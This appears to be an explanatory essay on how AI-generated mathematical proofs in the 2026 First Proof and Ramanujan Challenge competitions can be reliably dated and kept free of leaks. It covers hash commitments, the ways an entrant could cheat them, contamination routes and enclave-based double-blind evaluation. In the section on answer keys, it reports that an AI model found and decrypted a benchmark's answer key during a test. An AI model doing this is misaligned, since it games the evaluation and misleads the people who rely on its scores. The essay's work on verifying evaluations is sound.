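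A trustworthy date would not have exposed the trick. A digital signature covers a file's hash, and the team showed that a signature on one of the twelve files was also valid for the other eleven. An honest timestamping authority would therefore have certified all twelve predictions without knowing it. Inspecting the opened file would not have helped either, because each file contained a single candidate's name and no sign of the others.

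A salt does not prevent this kind of cheating and may even make it easier. The extra data that produces a collision looks random, as a salt does, so an entrant using a broken hash function could hide that data in the salt. The organisers can prevent this by naming a secure hash function in the rules. Stevens and colleagues expected SHA-1, which many people used in place of MD5, to fail eventually as well. A team that included Stevens published the first SHA-1 collision in 2017.

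### Many commitments and unopened ones

Even with a sound hash function, an entrant can cheat by making many commitments and opening only one. Ten yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answer sheets, and a short program can commit to all of them in under a second. Once the answers are out, the entrant opens only the commitment to the fully correct sheet, which is valid and correctly dated like all the others.

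If the rules allow a separate hash for each question, an entrant can cover every outcome of the ten questions with only twenty commitments, a "yes" and a "no" for each. An entrant that would settle for nine correct answers out of ten needs only 128 complete sheets. For the first seven questions, it uses a Hamming code, a set of 16 answer patterns that always includes one with at most one mistake. It then combines each pattern with all eight possible sets of answers to the last three questions. If an entrant commits to just two sheets with opposite answers, one of them will score at least five.

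Nobody can list every possible proof of a research problem in this way, but a company could commit to fifty attempts, wait for the official solution, and open the attempt that most resembles it. Even if every word of that attempt dates from before L, the company has used the solution to choose which attempt to show, and a mathematician reading the opened proof could not tell that the other forty-nine exist.

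Organisers can require entrants to list every commitment in a public register before the deadline, as in the Ramanujan Challenge of 2026, and can refuse to consider any that are missing. Readers can then see whether a correct answer was an entrant's only attempt or one of a thousand. Organisers can also limit the number of commitments per entrant, but they have to know who the entrants are, or one company could enter under several names.

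The rules must also specify what the hash covers. An entrant allowed to publish only one value could publish the root of a hash tree built from 1,024 answer sheets, then later reveal one sheet and the ten hashes that connect it to the root. To prevent this, the rules should require a direct hash of a single file that contains one answer to each question.

A company may also never open its commitment. If it finds that its answer was wrong, it can stay silent, and outsiders can't tell whether the 64 digits stand for a failed proof, a lost file or random noise. To deal with this, organisers can require each entrant to open all its registered commitments by a fixed date, and count any that stay closed as wrong. This penalty may not deter a company that would find a bad proof more embarrassing than a missing one, so organisers could also publish the names of entrants that fail to open.

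Opening every commitment can do damage, for instance by exposing test questions that the organisers want to reuse. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system in which the people who supply and check the tests commit to hashes of the questions and answers, then later reveal a random selection for inspection. (The sealed exam that Cruz and Aji propose also uses a hash to show that nobody has altered the tasks.) Random opening can miss some cheating. If 5 of 50 committed items are faulty and the organisers open 10 at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty item is about 69%. The committer must have no say in the selection.

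### Encryption with a delayed key

Instead of publishing a hash, an entrant can publish the whole answer as an encrypted file and release the key later. The mathematicians behind First Proof encrypted their own solutions. Because the file is public from the start, the committer cannot lose it and only has to keep a short key. But anyone who gets the key early can read the whole answer, whereas a 256-bit hash is far too short to contain a twenty-page proof, so even someone who broke the hash function could not recover the proof from it.

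Encrypting an answer does not always commit the entrant to it, either. For example, a cipher might add a secret key to the answer digit by digit, dropping any carry, so that the key 265 turns 417 into 672. After the official release, the entrant could say that the key was 779, which decrypts 672 to 903. This cipher hides the answer perfectly, but the entrant can later claim any three-digit answer by choosing a suitable key. Modern ciphers are harder to abuse, but with some common ones, including AES-GCM, a cheat can construct a file that decrypts to different texts under two keys. The entrant can rule this out by publishing a hash of the key along with the encrypted file.

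The committer could still refuse to release the key, but time-lock encryption removes that choice. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner described a puzzle that anyone can solve to unlock a file. Solving it takes a long series of calculations, and more computers don't speed this up because each step needs the result of the one before. The opening date is hard to predict because it depends on how fast computers become. Rivest set a puzzle in 1999 that was supposed to last 35 years, and the programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing.

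A newer method uses a randomness beacon that several organisations run together. The entrant encrypts the file so that the value the beacon issues at a chosen future time will unlock it, whether or not the entrant still wants it opened. If enough of the organisations conspire, they can produce the value early and read the file, and if too many shut down before that time, nobody can open it by this method.

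## What happened when mathematics challenges collected dated solutions?

In 2026 two groups of mathematicians published problems, kept their own solutions sealed for a time, and invited anyone with an AI system to try. First Proof let entrants decide how to date their answers, and their methods varied widely. Five months later, the Ramanujan Challenge listed each entry in a public register with a hash and a time.

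### First Proof, February 2026

First Proof's eleven organisers released their ten questions on 5 February and posted their own encrypted solutions. Abouzaid and colleagues allowed AI systems to search the web, asked participants for complete transcripts, and invited people to share results online before the official solutions came out. They described the exercise as an experiment and not yet a benchmark. Their paper contains no grading scheme or procedure for dating an answer.

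The solutions opened late on 13 February, and OpenAI posted its attempts at about the same time, so the time zone matters. At the launch, Scientific American reported only that the solutions would decrypt "just before midnight". *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung et al., 2026) gives the time as 11:59 p.m. Pacific, or 07:59 UTC on 14 February. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI dates its post to 12:00 a.m. Pacific, one minute later. Had the deadline been in Eastern time, OpenAI would have posted about three hours after the solutions opened, long enough for a model to rewrite all ten. Hardly anyone could read ten unfamiliar proofs and write up rival attempts in one minute, so the posting time alone makes it very unlikely that OpenAI copied from the official release.

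OpenAI had announced its results earlier that evening. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, links to a post on X in which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the ten attempts probably held up. The number in an X post's web address encodes the posting time, which for this post was 7:43 p.m. Pacific on 13 February, more than four hours before the solutions opened. Neither Howlett nor OpenAI's account of 20 February mentions a hash or an advance copy to the organisers, so it is unclear whether Pachocki's post included a hash. If it did, C for the whole file was 7:43 p.m. or earlier; otherwise, the post dates only OpenAI's claim, not the proofs behind it.

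Google DeepMind's date is easier to establish. The team behind its Aletheia agent did not have internal permission to publish before the release, so it e-mailed its solutions to the organisers at 11:07 p.m. Pacific, 52 minutes before the deadline. The team made them public on 18 February. Mohammed Abouzaid, the lead organiser, confirmed in the same online thread that the solutions existed before the deadline.

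An e-mail to the organisers can serve much the same purpose as a hash. It reveals nothing new, because the recipients already have the solutions, and it prevents the sender from quietly dropping a bad answer afterwards. Outsiders must rely on the recipients to confirm that the published files match the ones they received. That is a small requirement here, since none of First Proof's organisers worked or consulted for an AI company during the project, but a hash posted the same evening would have let anyone check the files.

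The e-mail also left out one solution. DeepMind ran two versions of Aletheia, A and B, on different base models, and for question 10 the team sent B's solution under A's file name instead of A's own. The score doesn't change, because reviewers judged both solutions correct. But the omission weakens a smaller claim by Feng and colleagues, who credit version A with finding the best possible complexity bound for question 10 on its own. That result is in the omitted file, so the only evidence that it predates the release is the company's own statement.

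The team's dated submission included its first estimate of which solutions were correct. This was sensible because anyone who grades a proof after reading the official one may be swayed by it. After the deadline, the team consulted more experts and concluded that six solutions were correct, those to questions 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The reviewers were unanimous except on question 8, where five of seven accepted the proof and the others wanted more detail. For the remaining four questions, both versions of Aletheia either reported that they had no solution or ran out of time.

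Smaller entrants kept running records of their work. *A First Proof Sprint* (Corneli, 2026) documents about 55 hours with Claude and Codex between 11 and 13 February, saved as more than 200 versions in Git. *Diary on the "First Proof" Competition* (Althofer and Wolz, 2026) describes two retirees' quick attempts, recorded on their own website with entries from 10 February. Neither record is strong evidence of a date, but Corneli's shows how the work developed, which even a perfectly dated hash of the final document would not. The AI systems drafted ten proofs in under two hours, and the project at first treated all ten problems as solved. It then revised this to a mixture of proved, partial and conditional results as one system criticised another's arguments.

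Public sharing during the week also created a possible leak unrelated to the organisers' encrypted file. A rival's agent could have found an entrant's partial solution with an ordinary web search.

### What a timestamp could have settled about OpenAI's attempts

OpenAI's model was still being trained during the test. James Lee, a researcher at the company, recalled trying it on the problems over the first weekend, when it could already solve questions 9 and 10. As training continued, the team believed it solved at least three more, including question 6 and, two days later, question 4. The later proofs therefore came from a different version of the model than the one that began the week, and OpenAI does not list what it was trained on in between.

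OpenAI staff suggested retries, sought clarifications after expert feedback, picked the best attempts, and passed proofs back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. OpenAI concedes that the process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation". First Proof's guidelines ruled out human mathematical ideas but left room for argument about what counts as one. Feng and colleagues thought a request for clarification might be acceptable if the entrant published the full transcript, though they noted that only an expert would know which weak point to ask about. They avoided the problem by pasting in the questions unchanged and never replying to the agent, but they did use their expertise to choose a preferred solution from the two versions.

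OpenAI could not offer a full transcript. Its researchers had not kept clear records of their prompts, according to The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research*. OpenAI later published an appendix of examples meant to imitate the exchanges. It also said that it had found a method that needed no human help, but had tried it on only one of the proofs. Reconstructed examples can show that a certain kind of prompting works, but not what staff typed in the second week of February.

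The expert feedback raises doubts about contamination as well as credit. Some of the mathematicians who contributed questions to First Proof had solved them with collaborators, so a few people outside the group knew the solutions. A specialist whom OpenAI consulted could have heard about one of these solutions and inadvertently revealed part of it in a comment on a draft. There is no evidence that this happened, but a timestamp on the finished proof could not rule it out.

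OpenAI withdrew one of its six claimed solutions, the proof for question 2, within a week. It had read the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis and accepted that the proof was wrong. That left questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. The error is mild evidence against contamination on question 2, since a copied solution would probably have been right, but it isn't evidence about the other five.

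The table sets out what a hash published on the evening of 13 February could have done about each doubt.

| Doubt about OpenAI's attempts | Would the hash remove it? | What would help more |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copied the official solutions after they opened | Yes | Nothing further needed |
| The system used an older source | No | A log of its searches and a check of its training data |
| Training during the week brought in material about the problems | No | A copy of the model frozen before 5 February |
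| Staff or experts supplied ideas | No | Complete transcripts |
| People chose the best of many attempts | No | Every attempt, including the failures |
| A proof is wrong | No | Review by specialists |

Only the first doubt depends on the final hour, and the posting time had already resolved most of it. Hashes would have been more useful earlier in the week. Staff could have spent a few minutes each night publishing a hash of that day's complete transcripts, then released all the transcripts afterwards. Readers could then have counted the attempts and seen which ideas the model had produced before anyone commented on them.

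Solutions to at least two questions could have drawn on an older source. Howlett reports that a proof nearly identical to the one for question 9 already existed, and that a web archive held a sketch of the proof for question 1. No system completed the sketch, but OpenAI and DeepMind both count question 9 among their successes. In the organisers' own trials, AI models produced confident proofs of all ten statements, but only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct. For question 9, then, DeepMind's C came before the official release, and L came earlier still.

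Question 7 is a better candidate for an uncontaminated result. Shmuel Weinberger, one of the organisers, had listed it as an open problem in a 2023 book, and he and two colleagues kept their later solution unpublished until the release. Version B of Aletheia produced a proof that all three reviewers accepted. It also used about ten times as much computing as DeepMind had previously seen the agent use on a problem, which would be unexpected if it had simply found the answer somewhere. But rebuilding an argument from a hint can also take a long time, so the heavy computing is at most supporting evidence.

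By these estimates, OpenAI and DeepMind between them solved eight of the ten questions but had only three in common (5, 9 and 10). Ranking the two systems on that basis would be rash because DeepMind ran each version without intervention and reported the better of two solutions, while OpenAI's staff intervened and nobody can now count the interventions.

### The Ramanujan Challenge's register

The Ramanujan Challenge came from a research group at the Technion in Haifa that uses computers to find formulas for constants such as π. Ramanujan Machine Group (2026), in *The Ramanujan Challenge For AI*, set eight questions whose proofs the authors knew but had not published, and two conjectures that nobody in the group could prove. The first question concerns a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on without end. It begins

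−42 + 396/(−1047 + 38400/(−4340 + …))

and the task is to prove that it equals 6/(3 − π). Anyone with a calculator can see that the claim is plausible. Stopping at −4340 gives −42.37505, and 6/(3 − π) is −42.37508. Thousands of further digits would not amount to a proof, which is why such formulas suit a test of this kind. Entrants could be confident that the statement was true and still have everything left to do.

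The group disclosed little about how it sealed its own answers. In the challenge paper, it wrote only that the proofs "will remain encrypted for a short initial period", and didn't mention a method, a key or a hash. Entrants therefore had to trust that all eight proofs existed in July and that the group later released the same solutions it had sealed. The wording of question 8 is a small reason to want stronger evidence. The question is listed among the proved results, but it reads "we conjecture that", while the other seven ask for a proof. The group dropped those words from its later paper, so they were probably a slip. A published hash of the solutions would have let readers confirm afterwards that the file had contained a proof of question 8 all along.

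Ramanujan Machine (2026) handled entrants' answers much better. The challenge's web page set a window from 1 July to 23:59 UTC on 1 August and encouraged participants to submit through the page, which published each submitter's name, a SHA-256 hash and the time in UTC. The organisers welcomed public discussion but asked people not to post complete solutions before 1 August. Entrants with a dated hash had less reason to publish early, but the request still depended on people respecting it.

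The register has 163 entries. The first two arrived on the evening of 1 July, and 30 came on the final day, 12 of them in the last ten minutes. People chose what names to enter, including initials, a website and the number 11. The group's own site recorded the entry times, though anyone could have saved a copy of the table as it grew.

Two of the hashes appear twice. One participant entered the first on 16 July and the second on 20 July, then entered both again on 24 July, ten seconds apart. Identical hashes mean identical files, so the later entries contain nothing new and the earlier dates still stand. The repeats may have been a mistake or deliberate. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that people sometimes entered one package of files for several problems, but the register has no column for the problem, so nobody can tell from the table whether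 that happened here. The repeats also show that these files were entered without a fresh salt, though this hardly matters for a proof of several pages.

The page also leaves unclear whether a hash covers a single document or a whole package. An entrant who kept only the PDF of a proof might find years later that it doesn't match the hash, which was computed from an archive that also contained the code.

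The last entry is timestamped 00:01:49 on 2 August, nearly three minutes after the deadline. The same participant had submitted another file at 23:58:59. Sorani and colleagues do not say whether they counted the late one. The delay gives little reason to suspect copying, because even if the official solutions had appeared at midnight, the entrant would have had less than two minutes to use them. The late entry does raise the question of whether the organisers applied the deadline equally, which people outside the team can ask only because the register is public.

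### From 163 entries to 54 correct proofs

Sorani and colleagues count 228 submissions, 65 more than the register contains, and don't explain the difference. The organisers had also invited submissions by e-mail, which may account for some of it, and Sorani and colleagues may have counted a package once for each problem it addressed. The organisers encouraged use of the register but did not require it, so a submission's absence from the table doesn't prove that it wasn't made in time.

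Of the 228 submissions, 207 clearly concerned a particular problem, and 39 of those were earlier versions of work that the same person later resubmitted. The organisers set these aside, which left 137 answers to the eight main questions and 31 to the conjectures. This fairly avoids counting one person's work several times, but it complicates the dates. If someone submits a flawed proof on 3 July and a repaired one on 30 July, the register contains two hashes under one name. An outsider who sees only the first might credit that person with a solution four weeks too early.

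Reviewers judged 54 of the 137 written proofs correct and 30 partly successful, and found major problems in the other 53. Question 1 received eleven correct proofs, while Question 5, on Catalan's constant, received the fewest, with two. Some correct proofs took a different route from the official ones, and a person with no higher mathematical education found a proof simpler than the official one. A different route is evidence that an entrant had not seen the sealed solution, because someone who had would most likely have followed it.

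The submissions ran to 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code. A computer can hash that much material in moments, but checking it took until late November. Each part of a submission had a single human reviewer, who used AI assistance, so some verdicts may be wrong. The organisers also tested whether AI models could do the grading unaided. Giving the models structured summaries of each submission reduced the share of written proofs they wrongly accepted from 7.1% to 4.9%. The summaries also made the models reject more correct proofs, and overall agreement with the human reviewers did not improve.

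One entrant used Lean to prove one of the two conjectures, which states that a certain integral, built from a polynomial associated with a knot, equals 4π²/85. The person who posed the problem thought several of the other proofs also looked right. The second conjecture, which concerns a 1979 argument by Roger Apéry, received only partial solutions and remains open. Contamination is less of a worry for the proved conjecture than for any of the eight questions, because the organisers had no proof to leak. An entrant could still have come across a forgotten paper or picked up an idea from the public discussion.

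The organisers had promised to credit accepted proofs of the conjectures in order of submission. A register of hashes suits this well, but if the earlier of two files has a gap, the organisers still have to decide whether that file counts as a proof.

Outsiders cannot make any of these comparisons. The published verdicts carry no names, and the organisers shuffled their order within each problem so that nobody could match them with the public register. This protects people who submitted a bad proof under their own name, many of them amateurs, but it also prevents readers from finding out how soon the first correct answer to each question arrived, or whether the entry from 2 August was any good. An entrant who wants recognition can open the commitment, but nobody else can open it for them.

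For anyone interested in what AI can do, a larger gap is the incomplete information about how entrants produced their proofs. Fifty-three of the 137 submissions to the main questions named no AI tool. Sorani and colleagues believe that these entrants used AI but didn't report it. They may well be right, given how many of the others relied on it, but a hash and a timestamp can't confirm it. The same gap weakens the comparison between models. Among the submissions that named their tools, those made with OpenAI's GPT and Codex had the highest share of correct written proofs. But entrants chose both their tools and their problems, and the figures leave out the almost two-fifths of submissions that named no tool.

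Even a truthful list of tools would reveal little about how entrants and models divided the work. When the organisers posted the questions, the leading models could not solve any of them from a single prompt. The successful entrants presumably did more than paste in a question and wait, unless they had a stronger system or let an agent run for days. Some may have supplied the decisive idea themselves and used a model only to write it up. The register does not distinguish these cases, since it records only a name, a 64-digit hash and a time for each entrant.

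## Can the setters of a fresh problem keep its solution secret?

First Proof and the Ramanujan Challenge both sealed their official solutions until a set date. The seal doesn't cover drafts, chats and older papers that may contain the same argument. Setters can't prove that nothing leaked, but they can record who or what had access to each problem and its solution, and from what date, so that outsiders can judge how likely an early L is.

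*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to reconstruct most of such a record for First Proof's second round, in which the organisers themselves ran four AI systems on ten new problems.

| Who or what had access | When | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| Authors and their co-authors | From the day they solved the problem, in some cases years earlier | The solution |
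| One referee for each official solution | Spring 2026 | The solution |
| AI models used to screen the problems | 23–30 April | The problem only |
| The four systems under test | 28 May–1 June | The problem only |
| Graders | 4–5 June | The official and AI solutions |
| The public | 10 June | Everything |

The graders met after the four systems had finished, so a careless grader could not have affected the answers, but anyone who knew a solution before 28 May could have done so by revealing it.

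### Trying the problem on commercial models

The easiest way for setters to find out whether current models can already solve a problem is to try it on them, but this sends the problem to a company whose next model may be tested on it. Before the first batch, Abouzaid and colleagues tried about 20 questions on models from Google and OpenAI. They turned off the setting that shares chats for training, but Google still kept the chats for 3 days and OpenAI for 30. The last trials were on 4 and 5 February, so OpenAI could have held those chats until early March, three weeks after the solutions came out. As the mathematicians read the terms of service, OpenAI could keep a chat even longer once it had removed the link to the user. Google could keep one for up to three years if a human reviewer had looked at it.

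The prompts contained the questions but not the mathematicians' solutions, so they mainly gave away advance notice of the problems. A company could in principle use that notice to prepare, which was also Paul Romer's worry about FrontierMath. The mathematicians limited what they revealed by choosing not to go back and forth with the models, since a setter who keeps correcting a model's mistakes ends up typing the solution into the chat.

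A chat also contains the model's reply, so the correct proofs that models produced for questions 9 and 10 were on a company's servers by the day the questions came out. If a later version of the company's model had trained on those chats, its success on these questions would have been contaminated in the strict sense, though the solutions would have come from an earlier version.

Under stricter rules for the second batch, authors promised not to discuss their problems with any AI system except under zero data retention, where the provider agrees not to keep the prompts or replies. In April they queried models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on these terms, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of the models solved any of the ten problems that the organisers eventually used.

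ChatGPT 5.5 Pro wasn't available with zero data retention, so the organisers screened the problems only against weaker models. It was then one of the four systems tested, and the main model in two of the others. The organisers' choice protected secrecy but gave them less reason to believe that the problems were hard, and seven of the ten had a passing answer from at least one system.

Gilbert, who contributed a problem, recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the zero-retention versions also made no web queries and sometimes invented references. A model that cannot search the web is poorly suited to checking whether the answer is already online. Setters could search the literature separately, but using a commercial AI system to do so would bring back the retention problem.

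Gilbert also describes mathematicians warning one another not to test their questions on existing AI systems or run proofs through them. Following this advice would close this route, but setters may then publish an untested problem that any subscriber to those systems can solve in a few minutes.

### Can a chat reach a later model?

The mathematicians have a second reason for caution. In 2026, two of them publicly asked whether unfinished work from their own chats had helped OpenAI's models.

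Andreas Thom is a group theorist at TU Dresden. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), he and a colleague had spent months working on related problems in ChatGPT when OpenAI announced on 1 August that its Astra model had constructed the first non-sofic group (roughly, a group that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate). Thom asked OpenAI whether the chats had entered the training data and whether the system could read them while it worked on the proof. He says Mark Sellke replied in one line that this had not happened. Thom thinks the reply dealt only with direct access.

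Thom's suspicion rests partly on the method Astra used. Most researchers favoured a different approach, and he was surprised that Astra had taken the one he had used with Gabor Kun. This is weak evidence, since a model could have learned the approach from published papers or arrived at it independently. On 29 June Thom had switched off training on his chats, but the setting did not cover earlier ones. He doesn't claim to have proof, and has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial.

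Tristan Buckmaster raised the same question about the drafts that he and Levent Alpöge had put into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. He dates the pair's main advance to 15 August. OpenAI says that on 28 August it began training the model that found the proof. Given these dates, material from the drafts could have reached the model, as OpenAI concedes, but the dates give no reason to think that it did.

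Axios reports that OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default and that people with personal accounts can opt out. OpenAI says that before it uses ChatGPT conversations to improve its models, it separates them from user accounts and filters out identifying information. This protects the user's identity but does little for a mathematician who wants to keep a lemma secret, because the lemma is just as useful without a name attached.

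A company also cannot always keep to its usual retention period. A court order in OpenAI's dispute with the *New York Times* forced it to retain consumer ChatGPT and API content while it challenged the order. Companies also have safety reasons to keep records, since some misuse becomes visible only over many interactions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes a planned OpenAI system that would send the company a narrow warning signal without showing it the prompts. If strong models become available on such terms, setters will be able to give a problem a proper trial while keeping its solution secret.

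Until then, a setter who has typed a solution into an ordinary account should treat the date they did so as a possible L for the company that provides the account, even if everyone else first saw the solution at its official release. Outsiders cannot check whether the chat reached the company's training data.

### Answers already in the literature

Even if setters keep their own files secret, someone else may have published the argument years earlier. The organisers of the second batch dropped two candidate problems for this reason. A model had immediately reduced one to a known result. An AI-assisted search on the other found a reference from which the answer followed quickly, and the problem's author withdrew it.

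However, a sketch of the proof for the first batch's question 1, which comes from quantum field theory, was already online. It was in a short note on the homepage of its author, Martin Hairer. He may have thought the note too slight to contradict the launch paper's assurance that no answer was online, and it was far less detailed than a publishable proof. But the question asks whether something is true, and a sketch is enough to reveal that. In the organisers' trials, ChatGPT quoted the note and wrongly claimed that it contained a detailed proof.

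Joe Kileel, who wrote Question 9, describes it as the fourth-order version of a theorem about third-order tensors that he and two colleagues published in 2024, and says that a model that found and understood the paper would have "a warm-start". The best answer in the trials came from a run in which the prompt told the model not to search the web. The model constructed the same algebraic relations as Kileel but gave a different proof that they worked. This suggests that it did some of the work itself, though the 2024 paper may have been in its training data.

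Problem 2 of the second batch shows how hard it is to say when a published result is a "close equivalent". A Möbius band is a strip of paper twisted and joined at its ends. Richard Schwartz proved in a 2025 paper that a smooth Möbius band that doesn't pass through itself must be more than √3 (about 1.73) times as long as it is wide. People already knew how to make bands only slightly longer than that. For First Proof, he replaced the smooth strip with a surface made of flat triangles. Placing each triangle in space shortens the edge on the strip's boundary and lengthens the other two. The task was to prove that √3 is still the limit.

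Schwartz chose this version so that an AI system couldn't just cite his theorem. It would have to find its own proof, or recognise that his paper was relevant, understand it and translate it into the new setting. He expected that a good graduate student who knew the paper would manage this fairly quickly, but that someone who didn't know it might need years.

Three of the four systems solved the problem, all by translating Schwartz's argument. One followed his paper line by line in places, reusing its terms and its labels B, T, D and H, without citing it. Reviewers noted that a journal would probably reject that version immediately if a human author submitted it. Another system used the same labels and cited two older authors but not Schwartz. The third cited him only as background to the other half of its proof. The fourth failed because it applied Schwartz's theorem directly, as though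 it covered the new case.

These three solutions are legitimate, apart from the missing citations, if the test measures whether a system can find a distant result and adapt it. They are weak evidence of original discovery, because the central idea was public well before the test. The second half of the line-by-line solution does contain a construction from six triangles that the reviewers found unexpected, so even one proof can mix borrowed and new work.

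The April trials were supposed to exclude problems that a system could answer by adapting a closely related published proof. Problem 2 passed because the models in those trials failed to adapt such a proof, but stronger systems did so a month later. Whether a published result counts as close to a problem therefore depends on the system's ability, and setters who screen with older models will tend to overestimate how far a problem is from published work.

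Systems can also overlook relevant published work. The setters' solution to part of Problem 3, a question about weighted coin tosses, uses a connection to a well-known conjecture in combinatorics, on which others had already published partial results. None of the four systems used the connection. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed almost exactly the theorem it needed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but the paper contains no such statement, so someone has to check a cited source before treating it as a leak.

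### Co-authors, referees and drafts

Several people usually know a solution before anyone publishes it. Seventeen mathematicians contributed the ten problems of the second batch, and at least three others had worked on the solutions or on the papers behind them. Each solution also had a referee, whom the author suggested. Including the four organisers, roughly thirty people probably knew at least one solution before the test.

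The more people who know a solution, the more likely it is to leak, even if each of them is careful. If each of thirty people had an independent 1% chance of letting it slip, the chance of at least one slip would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The 1% is invented, and most slips would go no further than a colleague who had never heard of First Proof. Still, setters should keep the group small, and a general assurance that everyone was discreet is less reassuring as the group grows.

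Six of the ten problems also belong to papers that their authors were preparing for publication, and such papers tend to circulate as drafts and come up in talks. Guth's problem came from an unpublished paper he had worked on as a postdoctoral researcher. If copies of it circulated, they don't seem to have helped, because no system made substantial progress on that problem.

First Proof asked problem authors to confirm that they would not work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. Abouzaid and colleagues do not describe the same condition for referees or for co-authors who were not contributors, but setters could extend it to them with little effort. Setters could also ask everyone who knows a solution to sign a short dated statement, before the problems come out, listing each talk, draft, web page and AI chat in which any part of the solution has appeared. People forget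 things, and a false statement would look the same as a true one, but making the list would at least prompt authors to check places such as old homepages.

As in the Ramanujan Challenge, an unexpected route to the answer is some evidence against a leak. For Problem 5, on a heat equation with random noise, one system departed from the human solution and proved a stronger intermediate result. When an answer closely follows the official solution, it is harder to tell whether the solution leaked, because two people who know the same field often find the same proof.

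### Answer keys on the web

A more basic problem for benchmarks that people reuse for years is that their questions and answers are often stored on public websites. In August 2025, researchers at Scale AI reported tests of search agents on three widely used benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the dataset, with the answers, on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%.

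This effect is small across a whole benchmark. A 15-point fall on 3% of the questions lowers the total score by less than half a percentage point. In a live evaluation with ten problems, however, one leaked answer can change the score by ten points. Blocking a single site doesn't rule out a leak, since copies may exist elsewhere.

Encryption helps, but an AI system may try to decrypt the file. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found and decrypted a benchmark's answer key during a test. A setter who only needs to prove that a solution existed can avoid this risk by publishing a salted hash of the solution and keeping the solution itself offline.

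### Testing without showing the problem

Evaluators need promises about retention because the company that runs a model can normally read their prompts. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to run a test without showing the company the prompts or the evaluator the model.

The method relies on a secure enclave, a protected environment that a special chip creates inside a computer. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also contains a secret key from the manufacturer, which it uses to sign a hash of the software running in the enclave. Anyone who knows the expected hash can then check that the enclave is running the intended software and nothing else.

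1. The company gathers the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator gathers the prompts and the scoring code.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave, which gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other privilege.
3. Each side asks the enclave for the signed hash of its software and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test to develop against.
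5. Each side uploads its real material in encrypted form, and may black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews what it can see of the other's code and approves the run.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side they agreed should have it.

In step 3, each side can send the enclave a fresh random number, which the signed report must include. An old report would lack it, so the number works like the beacon value in a dated file.

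A hidden line in the blacked-out code could copy the prompts and send them to the company. To prevent this, the proposal breaks programs into elementary operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that reveal no secrets and cannot send data anywhere. The two sides agree on a list of permitted operations, and a software tool confirms that the hidden parts use nothing else. The evaluator doesn't learn how the company combined the operations, but knows that none of them can send a prompt out of the enclave.

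The user must still trust the manufacturer to keep its keys safe, and outsiders can't inspect some of the chip's lowest-level software. A flaw anywhere in the operating system or the other trusted software could expose the prompts. Above all, the guarantee assumes that the manufacturer and the company that owns the computers don't conspire against the user.

That last assumption matters in the pilot, in which the team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had ever processed. An outside institute, AVERI, held the keys to the prompts and graded the replies. But Google owned both the model and the cloud that ran the enclave, and its services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. The evaluators could not inspect every part of Google's proprietary code or restrict it to the permitted list, because replacing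 it all would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its hash.

Trask and colleagues disclose these gaps, and AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing about them. The arrangement was still much better than an ordinary request to a commercial model, in which the prompts arrive on the company's servers. Here, Google would have had to deliberately subvert its own system to read them. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would remove one of the overlaps.

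The encryption slows the computing by less than 5%, and most of the effort goes into legal agreements and code review. The pilot needed only one graphics processor, but the largest models run on many at once, and linking enclaves on that scale is still future work. It would let setters like those of First Proof try their problems on a company's strongest model, even an unreleased one, without letting the company see the problems early.

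The method suits a model that works from the prompt alone. An agent that searches the web has to send queries outside the enclave, and a precise enough query can reveal the problem.

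## What does pre-registration add, judging by medicine and psychology?

Even when a solution has stayed secret and the answer is reliably dated, readers see only what the company chose to report. Medical researchers faced this problem long before AI companies did. A trial of a heart drug might record deaths, strokes, blood pressure and many other outcomes. If the drug does nothing and the researchers test ten independent outcomes, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one statistically significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If they then present a significant outcome as the one they had always meant to study, the data are real, but readers will think the risk of a false alarm was 5% rather than about 40%.

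Researchers have similar freedom in the analysis. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) lists some of the choices they make, such as how many people to recruit, which outliers to drop and which other variables to adjust for. Some researchers also check the data as they arrive and stop collecting when the result looks good. This matters even when researchers are honest, because seeing the data can influence a choice that seems reasonable in itself.

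Pre-registration should limit this freedom, because readers can compare the paper with the plan the researchers posted to a public registry beforehand. A team that wants to keep its plan private for a while can often delay the plan's release, or could publish a hash of it.

### Heart trials before and after the registry

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, where investigators must name a trial's primary outcome, the one by which they will judge the treatment. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Investigators had registered all of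 the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

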